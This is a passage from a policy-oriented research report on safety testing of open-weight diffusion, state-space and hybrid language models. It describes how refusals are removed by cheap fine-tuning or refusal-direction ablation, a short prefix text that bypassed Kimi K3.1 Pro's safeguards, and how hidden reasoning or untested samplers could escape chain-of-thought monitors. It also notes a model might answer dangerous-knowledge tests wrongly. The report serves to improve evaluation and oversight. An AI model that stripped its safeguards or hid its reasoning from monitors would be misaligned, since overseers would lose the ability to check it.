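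High compliance doesn't mean that the answers would help anyone carry out an attack. Compliance can also be missed when an answer begins by refusing and then supplies everything the user asked for, which CTC Sentinel calls "hedged compliance". A tester who identifies refusals by their opening words would record such an answer as safe.

### Tamper-resistant training

One response is to make refusals harder to remove. In some versions of tamper-resistant training, the developer simulates attacks while training the model and adjusts the weights so that each attack makes less progress. In others, the developer tries to make the model unlearn dangerous knowledge in a way that further training can't easily reverse.

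Researchers often measure how long a safeguard lasts in steps of harmful training, where a step is one update to the model's weights. Casper and colleagues found that further training had consistently undone ordinary safety training and unlearning within dozens of steps. Developers of special defences often report that their models withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but when other researchers attacked those models, the best defences lasted only several hundred steps.

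The difference probably arises because a developer who trains against a few known attacks tends to test against similar ones. Dombrowski and colleagues cite work showing that small changes in training settings can defeat defences described as tamper-resistant. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (May 2026) makes the same claim in its title. Defences that do survive several rounds of retraining tend to take away much of the model's general knowledge and fluency.

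Even a defence that worked as claimed might not cost an attacker much. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of steps of harmful training may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. If 5,000 steps cost $50 and the cost rises in proportion, a defence would have to last 500,000 steps to cost the attacker $5,000, which a criminal group could still afford. Collecting suitable training material might be a greater obstacle, but nobody has established how much it slows attackers down.

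*Fool's Gold* proposes deceiving attackers instead of resisting them. It relies on evidence that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it, so a defence can still affect the content of answers after an attacker has removed the refusals. The attacker would get a model that seemed cooperative but gave misleading answers. Other researchers have tried to teach models false beliefs about dangerous procedures. Casper and colleagues report that both ways of doing this, editing the weights and fine-tuning, still generalise unreliably, and that changing one belief can affect others.

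### Filtering the training data

Developers can also keep dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Removing its refusals then reveals little, because an attacker must also teach the model the missing subject.

Filtering dangerous material out of training data has lasted better than defences added after training. O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered material related to biological threats out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such material, and the filtering did not reduce their unrelated abilities. Bengio and colleagues describe filtering as ten times more effective against malicious fine-tuning than defences added after training. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, though it also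 removed many harmless documents.

Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can leave lasting gaps in a model's knowledge when developers remove material on a whole field of science or engineering. It works less well for narrow scientific topics and for tendencies such as producing abusive language. The details of the method also matter, since OpenAI tried one form of filtering on gpt-oss and found it ineffective. Filtering is particularly difficult for hacking because finding a flaw takes much of the same knowledge whether the user wants to exploit it or repair it.

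Filtering training data offers much less protection when someone gives the model the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues found that a model with little knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when the prompt included a relevant text. A person with the weights can connect the model to a search engine or paste in a scientific paper, and the usual defences of refusals and monitoring no longer apply. Some unlearning techniques reduced this problem at first, but further training undid their effect.

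A model that lacks background knowledge might still make worse use of a paper than one that has it, just as a novice who searches for a laboratory method may not recognise which source is wrong or which step is missing. Casper and colleagues knew of no study that had tested this directly in large models. Such a study would show how much protection filtering gives against someone with internet access.

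### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried a form of filtering on Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the largest open hybrids. When it announced the model on 23 October 2026, it said it had removed cyber-related data from the training text and from the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company wanted to keep the model's general coding skills without extending "the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with open weights.

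Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's own test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The filtering doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the score still rose by 47.7 points from K3 to K3.1 Pro, compared with 57.2 points without filtering, so filtering prevented only about a sixth of the increase. The remaining increase may have come from better general programming and planning, which Moonshot wanted to preserve.

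In independent tests on three new simulated computer networks, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found Kimi K3.1 Pro about level with Claude Mythos 5, a closed Anthropic model from June 2026. No open-weight model had reached that level on these tests before. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is only a partial test of what filtering can do. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of K3 with much more training after the main stage. Filtering the data for that later training could stop the model from gaining some new hacking skills, but it couldn't remove what K3 had already learned. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, trained their models from scratch on filtered data.

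Moonshot's comparison also leaves out attackers, who could recover some of the missing 9.5 points by training the released model on hacking tasks. Neither AsiaOne nor Constantin reports a test of how much data or money that would take, which is the most useful figure Moonshot could add. If a few hundred dollars were enough, the filtering would mainly have reduced misuse by people who run the model unchanged.

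### Removal from newer architectures

No published study appears to have measured how much money, data or time it takes to remove a diffusion language model's refusals. The removal of Stable Diffusion's safety filter is a poor guide to this, because the filter was separate from the model's weights.

The evidence on how easily safeguards can be removed from diffusion models that write text is only indirect. Xie and colleagues needed minutes of training to move LLaDA's refusals towards the middle of its answers. Removing the refusals could be just as quick, but it isn't the same task. Dream kept the internal safety mechanism of the autoregressive model it came from, so an attacker could start by targeting that mechanism.

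*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) reports an early attempt to remove refusals from an RWKV model, which has a fixed-size memory. Erasing the refusal direction made the model produce nonsense. The simplified example above helps explain why. Harmless requests had a refusal value of 1, so setting the value to 0 for every request may put the model in a state it never encountered in training. Only some models tolerate this. The nonsense came from a fault in the method, so it doesn't show that the model's refusals were especially secure.

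Bosco and Srinivasan also found that much of the apparent success of their attack on the hybrid Zamba2 came from damaging the model. They translated a refusal pattern from Llama and suppressed it in Zamba2's Mamba layers, and the attack succeeded on every request. But suppressing a random pattern with the same strength succeeded on 85% of them. The output was coherent only 68.3% of the time with the refusal pattern suppressed and 41.7% with the random one. When they repeated the test at different strengths and required coherent text, they could still remove most of the refusals.

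Neither they nor Young reports a cost in dollars. Young's methods left Qwen's hybrids with some of their refusals, but someone else had already removed nearly all of them from the larger model. In Kimi K3.1 Pro, also a hybrid, a short piece of text at the start of the answer bypassed the safeguards. A new architecture may therefore protect a model for as long as the existing tools don't fit it. Nothing so far suggests that the protection lasts, and once someone adapts a tool to one popular hybrid, others can use it on similar models.

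### What cheap removal means for release tests

The low cost of removing safeguards is the strongest argument for having developers test a model with its safeguards removed. If attackers can remove them for a few hundred dollars, a mid-sized developer can usually afford to do it first, although measuring what the model can then do costs more. Based on the evidence on filtering, the tester should also give the model search tools and relevant documents, since a model that fails a closed-book test may pass an open-book one. The tester should then retrain the model on the filtered subject to find out how long the gap in its knowledge lasts.

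Because safeguards can be removed cheaply, architecture-specific jailbreak tests are less useful as a defence against people who have the weights, but no less useful for protecting people who only use a product built on the model. The text that defeated Kimi K3.1 Pro exploited a weakness researchers had described in transformers two years earlier, so an existing test could have exposed the weakness before release. Architecture-specific tests would be more useful if a developer claimed that a new design made refusals hard to remove, since testing that claim would require attacks adapted to the design.

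Cheap removal of safeguards supports the argument, made by opponents of a special requirement, that a flaw in a weak model's refusals adds little risk. It weakens their case when a release is stronger than every earlier open model, because the model's refusals will do little to limit the added risk. Moonshot relied on a comparison with an existing open model when it kept K3.1 Pro's hacking score below that of DeepSeek V4.1-Flash. The gap is 4.7 points, and an attacker who recovered half of what the filtering removed would close it.

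## Which evaluation methods assume a transformer

A 4.7-point gap between two models' hacking scores is informative only if the test works equally well on both. It probably does, because an attempt to exploit a software flaw either succeeds or fails, regardless of the architecture of the model that wrote it. Written question sets and human grading apply to new architectures just as easily. For example, an expert can check a laboratory procedure for errors without knowing whether a diffusion model drafted it.

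Other tools depend on how the model produces its answer, because they use the probability of each word, the model's internal activity or the reasoning it writes down. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' inner workings, says that researchers developed such methods mostly on autoregressive transformers. A tool that doesn't suit a new architecture will often still produce a number, so the tester may not notice the problem.

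### Scoring answers by their probability

In many multiple-choice tests the model writes nothing. The tester calculates how probable the model finds each option and counts the most probable one as its answer. For an autoregressive model, the log-probability of an answer r with L tokens to a question q is a sum over the tokens:

log p(r | q) = Σᵢ log p(rᵢ | q, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁)

A single run of the model gives every term, so the result is exact. State-space and hybrid models also generate text from left to right, so the same formula works for them.

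A masked diffusion model can arrive at the same answer in many different orders. If it fills in a 20-token answer one token at a time, there are 20!, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, possible orders. Kuleshov and colleagues explain that the exact calculation is generally intractable, so researchers estimate a lower bound instead. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, the paper that introduced LLaDA, use this one:

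log p(r | q) ≥ average of [(L / l) × Σ log p(rᵢ | q, r with l tokens masked)]

For an answer of L tokens, the tester picks a random number l between 1 and L, masks l randomly chosen tokens, and adds up the log-probabilities the model gives to the masked tokens. The tester multiplies this sum by L / l to scale it up to the whole answer, then repeats the process with new random maskings and averages the results.

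*LLaDA 1.5* (2025) reports that the difference between the bound and the true value is negligible for a well-trained model. The random maskings are a bigger problem, as an invented example shows. A tester asks when the ferry leaves and scores two options, "twelve noon" (correct) and "eleven tonight" (wrong), counting each word as one token. With both words masked, the model gives each word of the correct option a probability of 0.2 and each word of the wrong option 0.1. With only one word masked, the other word is a strong clue, and the probabilities rise to 0.8 for the correct option's words and 0.5 for the wrong option's.

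| Words masked | Chance | "twelve noon" | "eleven tonight" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1/2 | 2 × ln 0.8 ≈ −0.45 | 2 × ln 0.5 ≈ −1.39 |
| Both | 1/2 | ln 0.2 + ln 0.2 ≈ −3.22 | ln 0.1 + ln 0.1 ≈ −4.61 |
| Average | | −1.83 | −3.00 |

The averages correspond to probabilities of 0.16 and 0.05, so the model clearly prefers the right answer. But if the tester saves time by using one random masking per option, then a quarter of the time "twelve noon" has both words masked and "eleven tonight" has only one. The scores are then −3.22 and −1.39, and the tester marks the model wrong. With three wrong options like "eleven tonight", this happens 7 times in 16.

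Masking the same number of words in every option would prevent the error in this example. *Improving Reasoning for Diffusion Language Models via Group Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that most of the noise comes from choosing the amount of masking at random, and suggests using fixed amounts.

The effect on real test scores is large. In *Efficient Self-Evaluation for Diffusion Language Models via Sequence Regeneration*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2026) scored LLaDA in three ways on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions. Guessing would get about 25% on either.

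| Model and scoring method | Runs per answer | ARC-Challenge | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, one masking | 1 | 30.6% | 21.2% |
| LLaDA, 32 maskings | 32 | 47.8% | 28.6% |
| LLaDA, regeneration score | 1 | 54.2% | 30.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, exact probability | 1 | 53.0% | 30.4% |

LLaDA scores below chance on graduate-level science questions when tested with one masking, but about level with Llama 3 when tested with the regeneration score. The regeneration score shows the model the complete answer, with nothing masked, and measures how strongly it would predict each word already there. This picks out the right option more often, although it isn't the probability that the model would write the answer. If the questions were about dangerous biology, a tester who used one masking could conclude that a knowledgeable model was harmless.

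More maskings reduce the noise but take more time. Nie and colleagues needed 128 for stable results with the formula above, and over 1,000 with an equivalent one that masks each token independently. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) gives 256 as the minimum for its own method and calls this "unbearably slow" next to the single run that an autoregressive model needs. It is faster to have the model answer with one letter. A one-token answer can be masked in only one way, so the noise disappears, but a model may know the answer and still be poor at matching it to a letter.

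Published scores are also hard to compare across architectures. In one table of base-model results, *LLaDA MoE v2* (2026) uses a different likelihood method for each of autoregressive, masked diffusion and block diffusion models. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) ranks answer options by a confidence score and states that this score does not estimate likelihood. These choices are reasonable for showing what each model can do, but a difference of a few points between two models may come from the scoring method.

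None of these masking methods fits DiffusionGemma directly, because it starts from random tokens instead of blanks. A tester could run it one token at a time and use the ordinary sum, but the result would describe only that mode. A simpler way to compare the dangerous knowledge of DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 would be to grade the answers both models write.

### Automated search for failures

Testers can't write every attack by hand, so they use programs that try many versions of a prompt and keep the most promising ones. Many of these programs estimate how close a failed attempt came to working by measuring the probability that the model will begin its answer with a chosen phrase of agreement, such as "Sure, here is".

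Targeting the opening words makes sense for an autoregressive model, because its first few words largely determine whether it refuses. This should also work for state-space and hybrid models. But in a diffusion model, a phrase in the middle of the answer can undo a refusal, so the opening may not be the best target. The opening's probability also changes from pass to pass. If the tester estimates it from random maskings, the noise may be larger than the real difference between two prompts, causing the program to keep the wrong one.

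A search poorly suited to the model finds few failures, which makes the model look safe. Yamabe and Sakuma's adapted attack on LLaDA-1.5 succeeded about four times as often as a similar attack designed for autoregressive models, which gives an idea of how much such a search could miss.

Some search programs work on any architecture because they use only the model's finished answers. In one common method, a second language model reads each refusal and rewrites the request. The tester still has to choose sampler settings for a diffusion model. Mo and colleagues built a search that varies those settings along with the text, which is unnecessary when testing an ordinary autoregressive model.

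### Reading a model's internal activity

A model's answers don't always show what knowledge it contains. It might answer a test of dangerous knowledge incorrectly, because of an accident of training or for some other reason, and receive a reassuringly low score. Researchers therefore train probes, small programs that use a model's internal activity to predict something about it, such as whether it represents a statement as true.

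In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tested whether probes can recover correct answers from Mamba even when the model has been trained to answer wrongly. They fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba model to answer correctly when a prompt mentioned "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it mentioned "Bob". They then trained probes on easy questions with "Alice" and tested them on hard questions with "Bob". The better probes could still recover the correct answers, scoring above 70%, where guessing would score 50%. Results were similar for BTLM, a transformer of similar size.

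The tuned lens also transferred to Mamba and RWKV. It translates the activity at each layer into a guess at the next token, which lets researchers see how the prediction develops. In both architectures, as in transformers, the guesses improved steadily from layer to layer. Paulo and colleagues explain that the lens works in all of these designs because each layer makes a small addition to a running total, which the lens reads.

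Steering, which adds a pattern to the model's activity to strengthen or weaken a behaviour, transferred less well. Across seven behaviours, the largest change in probability was 0.15 in Mamba and 0.20 in BTLM. Steering had little or no effect on refusal in either model. At around 7 billion parameters, it affected refusal less in RWKV than in Llama 2.

Bosco and Srinivasan found that removing a refusal pattern from Falcon-Mamba, a state-space model, made it answer about four times as many harmful requests. Paulo and colleagues' earlier experiment on Mamba might have led a tester in 2024 to conclude that refusal in state-space models was hard to influence. However, they had fine-tuned their model on a general chat dataset, so it may have had few refusals to begin with, and they measured its choice between two options instead of its written answers.

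Paulo and colleagues also found a steering method that depends on the fixed-size memory in Mamba and RWKV. They added a pattern for "use French" to RWKV's memory once, just before the model began a story about dogs, and it wrote the story in French. Steering the memory and the layer activity together had only slightly more effect than steering either one alone.

#### Do the same concepts appear inside both designs?

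Tools would transfer more easily if different architectures represented the same concepts in similar ways. Researchers compare these representations using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity into thousands of "features" that each respond to something fairly specific, such as dates or French words. *Towards Universality* (2024) found that most features were similar in Mamba and a transformer. Both models also used the same basic mechanism to complete repeated sequences, apart from a small difference in which position carried the information. But sparse autoencoders find only some of a model's features, and the rare ones they miss might differ between architectures.

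A newer comparison reports almost perfect agreement but is less convincing. Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, matched each of 12,288 features in a small Mamba model with its closest counterpart in a small Pythia transformer. They measured the overlap as

J = (tokens where both features respond) / (tokens where at least one responds),

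and called a pair aligned if J was above 0.35. By that standard, 99.98% of Mamba's features had a match. But the highest overlap for any pair was only 0.41, so even the best-matched features responded separately more often than together. The researchers chose the threshold after seeing the results and, as they acknowledge, had no baseline for how much overlap chance would produce. Their models had 130 million and 70 million parameters, far fewer than any model whose release would worry a regulator.

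#### Attention maps

Some tools rely on a component that the new architecture lacks. For example, researchers widely use attention maps, which show which earlier words a transformer draws on as it processes each new one, to trace where an answer came from. A pure state-space model has no attention, so researchers have had to build substitutes. *MambaLRP* (2024) traces an output back through Mamba's layers to the words that influenced it, and *LaTIM* (2025) estimates how strongly each pair of tokens interacts in both Mamba and Mamba-2.

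Hybrid models may be easier to misread because their attention maps look complete, but in Kimi K3 such maps would cover only 24 of 93 layers. A tester checking whether a safety rule from the start of a prompt still affected the answer could miss any influence that passed through the other 69.

#### Diffusion models

*Understanding AI from the Inside* describes the inner workings of diffusion language models as still poorly understood. DiffusionGemma should be one of the easier cases, since it is mostly a standard transformer. Yet Engels and colleagues struggled to make the logit lens, a simpler version of the tuned lens, work well on its middle layers. It did work on the vectors the model carries from one pass to the next. The researchers leave open whether a tuned lens would do better on the middle layers.

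Testers also have to decide when to read the model's internal activity. An autoregressive model writing 256 tokens produces 256 sets of activity in each layer, one per token. DiffusionGemma produces 256 per layer in every pass, or about 3,000 over 12 passes. A probe that reads only the prompt, before drafting begins, should still run on DiffusionGemma, but it would miss anything that goes wrong later. Bach and colleagues' detector for other diffusion models had this weakness, so they had to add signals that follow the draft from pass to pass.

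### Monitoring written reasoning

Testers read a model's written reasoning, called its chain of thought, to catch misbehaviour and to find faults in the test itself. For example, the reasoning may show that the model recognised a question from its training data or realised that it was being tested.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) gives two reasons why monitoring a model's written reasoning can work. The paper, by about 40 researchers from independent groups and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argues that models sometimes reason in writing out of habit and sometimes because they have to. They have to because information in a transformer moves up through the layers and can return to the lower layers only as written tokens. If a transformer has 60 layers and a plan takes 600 dependent steps, with one step per layer, the plan has to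 pass through written text at least nine times.

A model's written reasoning may not be understandable to people or include everything relevant, and some harmful actions may need too little reasoning to show up in it. Korbak and colleagues call the opportunity to monitor this reasoning fragile because several ordinary development choices could end it. Developers might train the reasoning to look acceptable, which would teach the model to hide its intentions, or use so much reinforcement learning that the text drifts away from readable English. They might also adopt an architecture that reasons in vectors and doesn't need to write its reasoning down.

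The paper recommends that developers measure how well others can monitor a model's reasoning and publish the results. It doesn't propose banning architectures whose reasoning people can't monitor, but it recommends that developers weigh that loss before going ahead with one. If they deploy the model, they should explain the decision in its system card, the document describing the model and its tests.

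#### What the DiffusionGemma audit covered

Engels and colleagues' audit of DiffusionGemma, published a year later, does much of what Korbak and colleagues asked for. Its most alarming figure, a ratio of 28.6 relative to Gemma 4, is calculated as if the model ran all 48 passes. DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16, which would reduce the ratio to roughly 7 to 10, even before counting what people can read between passes.

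The finding that DiffusionGemma is about as easy to monitor as Gemma 4 has some gaps:

- **Length:** the test answers ran over many blocks, and from block to block DiffusionGemma behaves much like an autoregressive model. Nobody has measured how well a monitor does when all the reasoning fits in one block.
- **Misbehaviour:** one set of tasks checked whether a monitor would notice the model cheating. DiffusionGemma never cheated on it, so the result says nothing about whether the monitor would have caught it.
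- **Amount of reasoning:** DiffusionGemma wrote less reasoning than Gemma 4 in every test. Longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor, so this may have put DiffusionGemma at a disadvantage.

A further difficulty is that a model may not settle on its text in the order it is read. Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, and told it to answer before explaining. Its leading guess changed from 12 to 9, and then to the correct answer, 8, once it had worked out the explanation. Someone who reads only the finished text can't tell whether the model settled on the answer or the explanation first.

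A monitor that also receives a diffusion model's intermediate drafts could detect whether the explanation influenced the answer. If the answer is settled in the first pass and the explanation takes ten more, the explanation probably had little to do with the answer. Engels and colleagues think such drafts might make a diffusion model easier to monitor than an autoregressive one, but reading every pass would be slower and more expensive.

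The audit applies only to the model as Google released it, and anyone with the weights can train it further. Engels and colleagues warn that heavy reinforcement learning could make the vectors between passes much harder to read. A company that fine-tunes DiffusionGemma to run its accounts would need to repeat at least part of the audit.

Neither paper includes a comparable audit of a state-space or hybrid model. Engels and colleagues list Mamba among the designs that can carry reasoning forward in a compressed vector. A large hybrid such as Kimi K3 is worth testing to measure how much hidden reasoning this allows in practice.

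### One success rate can hide a wide range

Even when a tool suits the architecture, testers usually run it at one setting. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, measured how much a model's resistance to jailbreaks can change when only the system prompt changes. A system prompt is the standing instruction that a business gives a model, such as "You are a maths teacher". The researchers prepared attacks on seven models with no system prompt, then reran the same attacks after adding one of five short personality descriptions, none of which mentioned safety.

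In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one description raised the attack success rate. The largest increase was in Llama-2-7B, where describing a conscientious personality raised one attack's success rate from 2% to 58%, or from 1 to 29 of 50 requests. Descriptions also lowered the rate in some cases. In Llama-3.1-8B, another attack's success rate fell from 54% to as low as 2%.

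No personality was consistently safe or dangerous. The conscientious description that raised the attack success rate on Llama-2-7B by 56 points for one attack raised it by 4 for another and had no effect on a third. Ordinary job descriptions had similarly mixed effects on Llama-2-13B, where the rate was 14% without a system prompt. "Philosophy tutor" raised it by 50 points and "performance engineer" lowered it by 10. Harmful requests made without an attack had a 0% success rate in every condition, so a basic refusal test would have shown no difference between the descriptions.

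Park and colleagues propose reporting a measure of stability along with the usual rate:

stability = 1 − 2 × (standard deviation of the attack success rates)

One attack had success rates of 90%, 82%, 86%, 38%, 52% and 72% against Llama-3.1-8B. The standard deviation is about 0.19, so the model's stability is 0.62. Without a system prompt, Llama-3-8B had nearly the same success rate, 88%, but its stability was 0.88. High stability can also mean that an attack nearly always succeeds, as it did against Vicuna-7B, which scored 0.98.

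All seven models are autoregressive transformers, most of them several years old, so the study isn't evidence that new architectures are less stable. It mainly varied prompts. The only sampler setting it varied was temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, and the changes persisted in that smaller check. The study is relevant here because it shows that transformers already need testing under more than one condition, and a diffusion model adds several conditions of its own.

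Six filling orders, four answer lengths, four block sizes and six system prompts make 576 combinations, or 28,800 answers with 50 requests each. Testers can reduce this by leaving out settings that make little difference. Mo and colleagues found that block size hardly affected the rate of harmful answers in their diffusion models, but answer length affected it, as did filling order when there was planted text. Using a single block size cuts the total to 7,200 answers. For a hybrid, it would be more useful to vary the position of a safety rule in a long prompt.

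The table sorts the tools by how well they carry over from autoregressive transformers.

| Group | Tool | Diffusion models | State-space and hybrid models | Likely error if used unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfers unchanged | Question sets with written answers | Work at stated sampler settings | Work | None specific to the architecture |
| Transfers unchanged | Human grading, and tasks a program can check | Work | Work | None specific to the architecture |
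| Transfers unchanged | Attack searches that use only finished answers | Work at stated sampler settings | Work | None specific to the architecture |
| Needs adapting | Multiple-choice scoring by probability | Needs many maskings or another score | Works unchanged | Noise makes a model look ignorant |
| Needs adapting | Attack searches that target an opening | Need other targets, later in the answer | Should work unchanged | Few failures found, so the model looks safe |
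| Needs adapting | Probes and lenses | Need a choice of pass and position | Need retraining, then often work | Missed knowledge or missed warning signs |
| Needs adapting | Removing refusals and training for harm | Needs a check for damage | Needs a check that the edit worked | Damage or leftover refusals look like inability |
| Needs adapting | Monitoring of written reasoning | Needs the intermediate drafts | Needs measuring | Hidden steps go unnoticed |
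| Needs adapting | A single attack success rate | Needs several lengths, orders and numbers of passes | Needs several prompts and rule positions | One good result hides bad ones |
| No equivalent | Exact probability of a longer answer | Only an estimated bound | Available | An estimate passes for an exact value |
| No equivalent | Attention maps | Available, with a new set for each pass | None in pure state-space models; partial in hybrids | Influence through other layers goes unseen |

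## How a requirement could be defined, and what it would cost

Kimi K3 has 24 attention layers and 69 layers with fixed-size memory. A rule that requires special tests for "new architectures" needs a definition that settles whether this design is a new architecture or a modified transformer.

DiffusionGemma is a harder case because a rule about architecture, read literally, might not cover it. According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, the model has the "exact same transformer architecture" as Gemma 4, and it can still write one token at a time. The main addition is a network that feeds the model's previous guesses back into it, which accounts for 7.8 million of the model's 25.2 billion parameters, or 0.03%.

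### Three possible triggers

The simplest trigger is a list of named families, such as diffusion, state-space and hybrid models. Developers could quickly see whether the rule covered them. But Google describes DiffusionGemma's method as "block-autoregressive" sampling, and a developer trying to avoid the rule could truthfully use the same term. The list also needs a cut-off for hybrids. A cut-off of one fixed-memory layer would cover trivial changes, while a developer could avoid a cut-off of half the layers by using slightly fewer.

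A regulator could instead define a new design by how the model works. A design would count as new if it changed the order in which words become final, the way the model stores what it has read, or the information it carries from one step to the next. Anyone with the weights could check whether a model meets this definition. But it would also cover some ordinary engineering. In speculative decoding, for example, a small model drafts about eight tokens and the large model checks them in a single run. If the check leaves the large model's word probabilities unchanged, earlier safety results still apply, so the rule would need an exemption. Some transformers also limit certain attention layers to recent text, which changes the model's memory but hardly makes the design new.

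Under a likeness trigger, the developer has to run the new tests unless measurements show that the model behaves like one that has already passed them. Unlike the similar comparison in the EU's Code of Practice, this one would not depend on which harms the company can foresee. Suppose the old and new models each answer 5% of 300 harmful requests. The margin of error on the difference is

1.96 × √(2 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 300) ≈ 0.035,

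so the developer could be fairly confident that the new model is no more than about 3.5 percentage points worse. With 100 requests, the margin would be 6 points.

The reliability of such a comparison depends on its tests, because two models can do equally well on plain requests and very differently with planted text. Small declines can also add up if developers compare each model with its predecessor, so the reference should be a model that went through the full set of tests itself.

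### Trying the triggers on hard cases

| Case | List of families | Change in generation or memory | No proof of likeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionGemma | Covered if the list names diffusion, but easy to relabel | Covered | Covered until Google shows that its refusals match Gemma 4's |
| Kimi K3, a hybrid with 24 attention layers | Depends on the cut-off | Covered | Covered unless a similar hybrid has passed |
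| A transformer that reasons in hidden vectors | Missed | Covered if the rule includes what passes between steps | Missed if the comparison uses only finished answers |
| An old model with a new sampler | Missed | Covered, but no new weights to hold back | Missed if the comparison concerns only the weights |
| GLM-5.3, retrained without a change of design | Missed | Missed | Covered if the comparison includes dangerous skills |
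| Apertus 1.5, which adds images and audio | Missed | Missed | Covered if the comparison includes the new inputs |

A transformer that reasons in hidden vectors could still write its answer one token at a time and refuse as reliably as before, so the difference would matter mainly to anyone monitoring its reasoning. Tse and colleagues want developers to state whether a model uses extended internal reasoning, and whether monitoring covers all of it or only the final output. A regulator could use that statement as part of the trigger for the requirement.

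New samplers are hard to cover with a pre-release requirement because they can appear after the weights are released. *Blurring the Block Boundaries* (November 2026) describes a sampler that works on the current block of text and the next one together. It runs on the DiffusionGemma weights, which Google had released in June. Those weights were already public, so the researchers who designed the sampler could not withhold them until it was evaluated.

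Changing the sampler can affect safety, though the size of the effect varies. In *DiffuGuard* (2025), an automated attack succeeded against LLaDA 39.2% of the time when the model settled its most confident words first, and 29.6% when it filled the blanks in random order. With planted text, the attack succeeded almost every time in either order. Random order also cut LLaDA's score in school mathematics from 74.7% to 63.9%, so some of the apparent safety may have come from worse answers. Since developers know that users will change the sampler, they can test a range of settings before release and report that range.

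A trigger based on architecture can miss large capability gains from later training. Z.AI made GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2, changing only the later training. According to the GLM-5.3 model card, the score on ExploitBench, a test of developing attacks on real software flaws, rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. On another exploitation test, the number of tasks solved within six hours rose from 39 to 130 out of 869.

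The Apertus team also left the architecture unchanged when it added images and audio. According to Xu and colleagues, both enter the model as tokens, so the team expanded the vocabulary from 131,072 entries to 266,440. An attacker can now hide a command in a picture, and the team's manual tests before release included such attacks.

No single trigger handles all these cases well. A workable rule could use how a model works to determine whether the developer must run a cheap set of tests, and use the model's measured similarity to previously tested models to determine which earlier results the developer may reuse. Whether the expensive tests are required would depend on dangerous capability, regardless of architecture.

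### A graduated set of tests

The scheme below combines the evidence and proposals discussed so far and is not an existing standard. It builds on a proposal by Tse and colleagues to base the level of testing on how an open-weight model compares with the best closed models. They recommend the most intensive evaluation, including outside audits, for releases that exceed those models, standardised protocols for releases that match them, and a simplified evaluation for weaker ones. Most new designs first appear in weaker models, so the scheme adds a fixed minimum of testing for new designs.

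| Level | Which releases | Tests before the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | Every new design | Harmful and harmless requests under about 20 settings; existing jailbreaks; planted text for diffusion models, or rules placed early in long prompts for hybrids; the same tests on the original if the model is a conversion |
| Intermediate | New designs close to the strongest open-weight models in any area of risk | The minimum, plus attack searches adapted to the design, an audit of hidden reasoning, and capability tests with the refusals removed |
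| Full | Any model near the frontier, whatever its design | Capability tests with the refusals removed, further training for harm, expert red-teaming, outside evaluators with access to the weights, and a staged release; new designs also complete the other two levels |

For DiffusionGemma, the 20 settings could combine five limits on the number of passes (4, 8, 16, 32 and 48), two temperature schedules and two confidence thresholds for keeping a word. A low attack success rate at four passes may only mean that the answers were gibberish, so the harmless requests serve as a check on whether the model still writes sensibly. One of the 20 settings may look unusually bad by chance, so the tester should rerun the worst one with fresh requests.

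A research group that publishes dozens of experimental versions could run the minimum evaluation on one representative version. It would need to test again only if it changed the training or the sampler enough to make the first result doubtful.

At the intermediate level, the tester has to check that the model is showing its full ability. According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, DiffusionGemma solved none of Google's Sudoku puzzles as released, but solved 84.4% of the puzzles in a separate test set after light fine-tuning on Sudoku. Someone who tested only the released model would have concluded that it could not do Sudoku, and the same mistake with a dangerous skill would be serious.

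Zhang names three main ways to test for dangerous capability: automated tests, expert red-teaming and human uplift trials, which measure how much better people do at a task with the model's help than without it. Uplift trials measure the danger more directly than benchmark scores do, but recruiting and training participants takes time. Zhang also quotes David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, who told the Canadian House of Commons that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Passing these tests should therefore allow a developer to publish a model, but should not count as certification that the model is safe.

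### What the tests would cost

The minimum needs little computing power. With 300 requests, 20 settings and 500 tokens per answer, the model writes

300 × 20 × 500 = 3,000,000 tokens.

Google's *DiffusionGemma the developer guide* gives a speed of more than 1,000 tokens a second on one high-end NVIDIA chip. At 1,000 tokens a second, the test takes 50 minutes.

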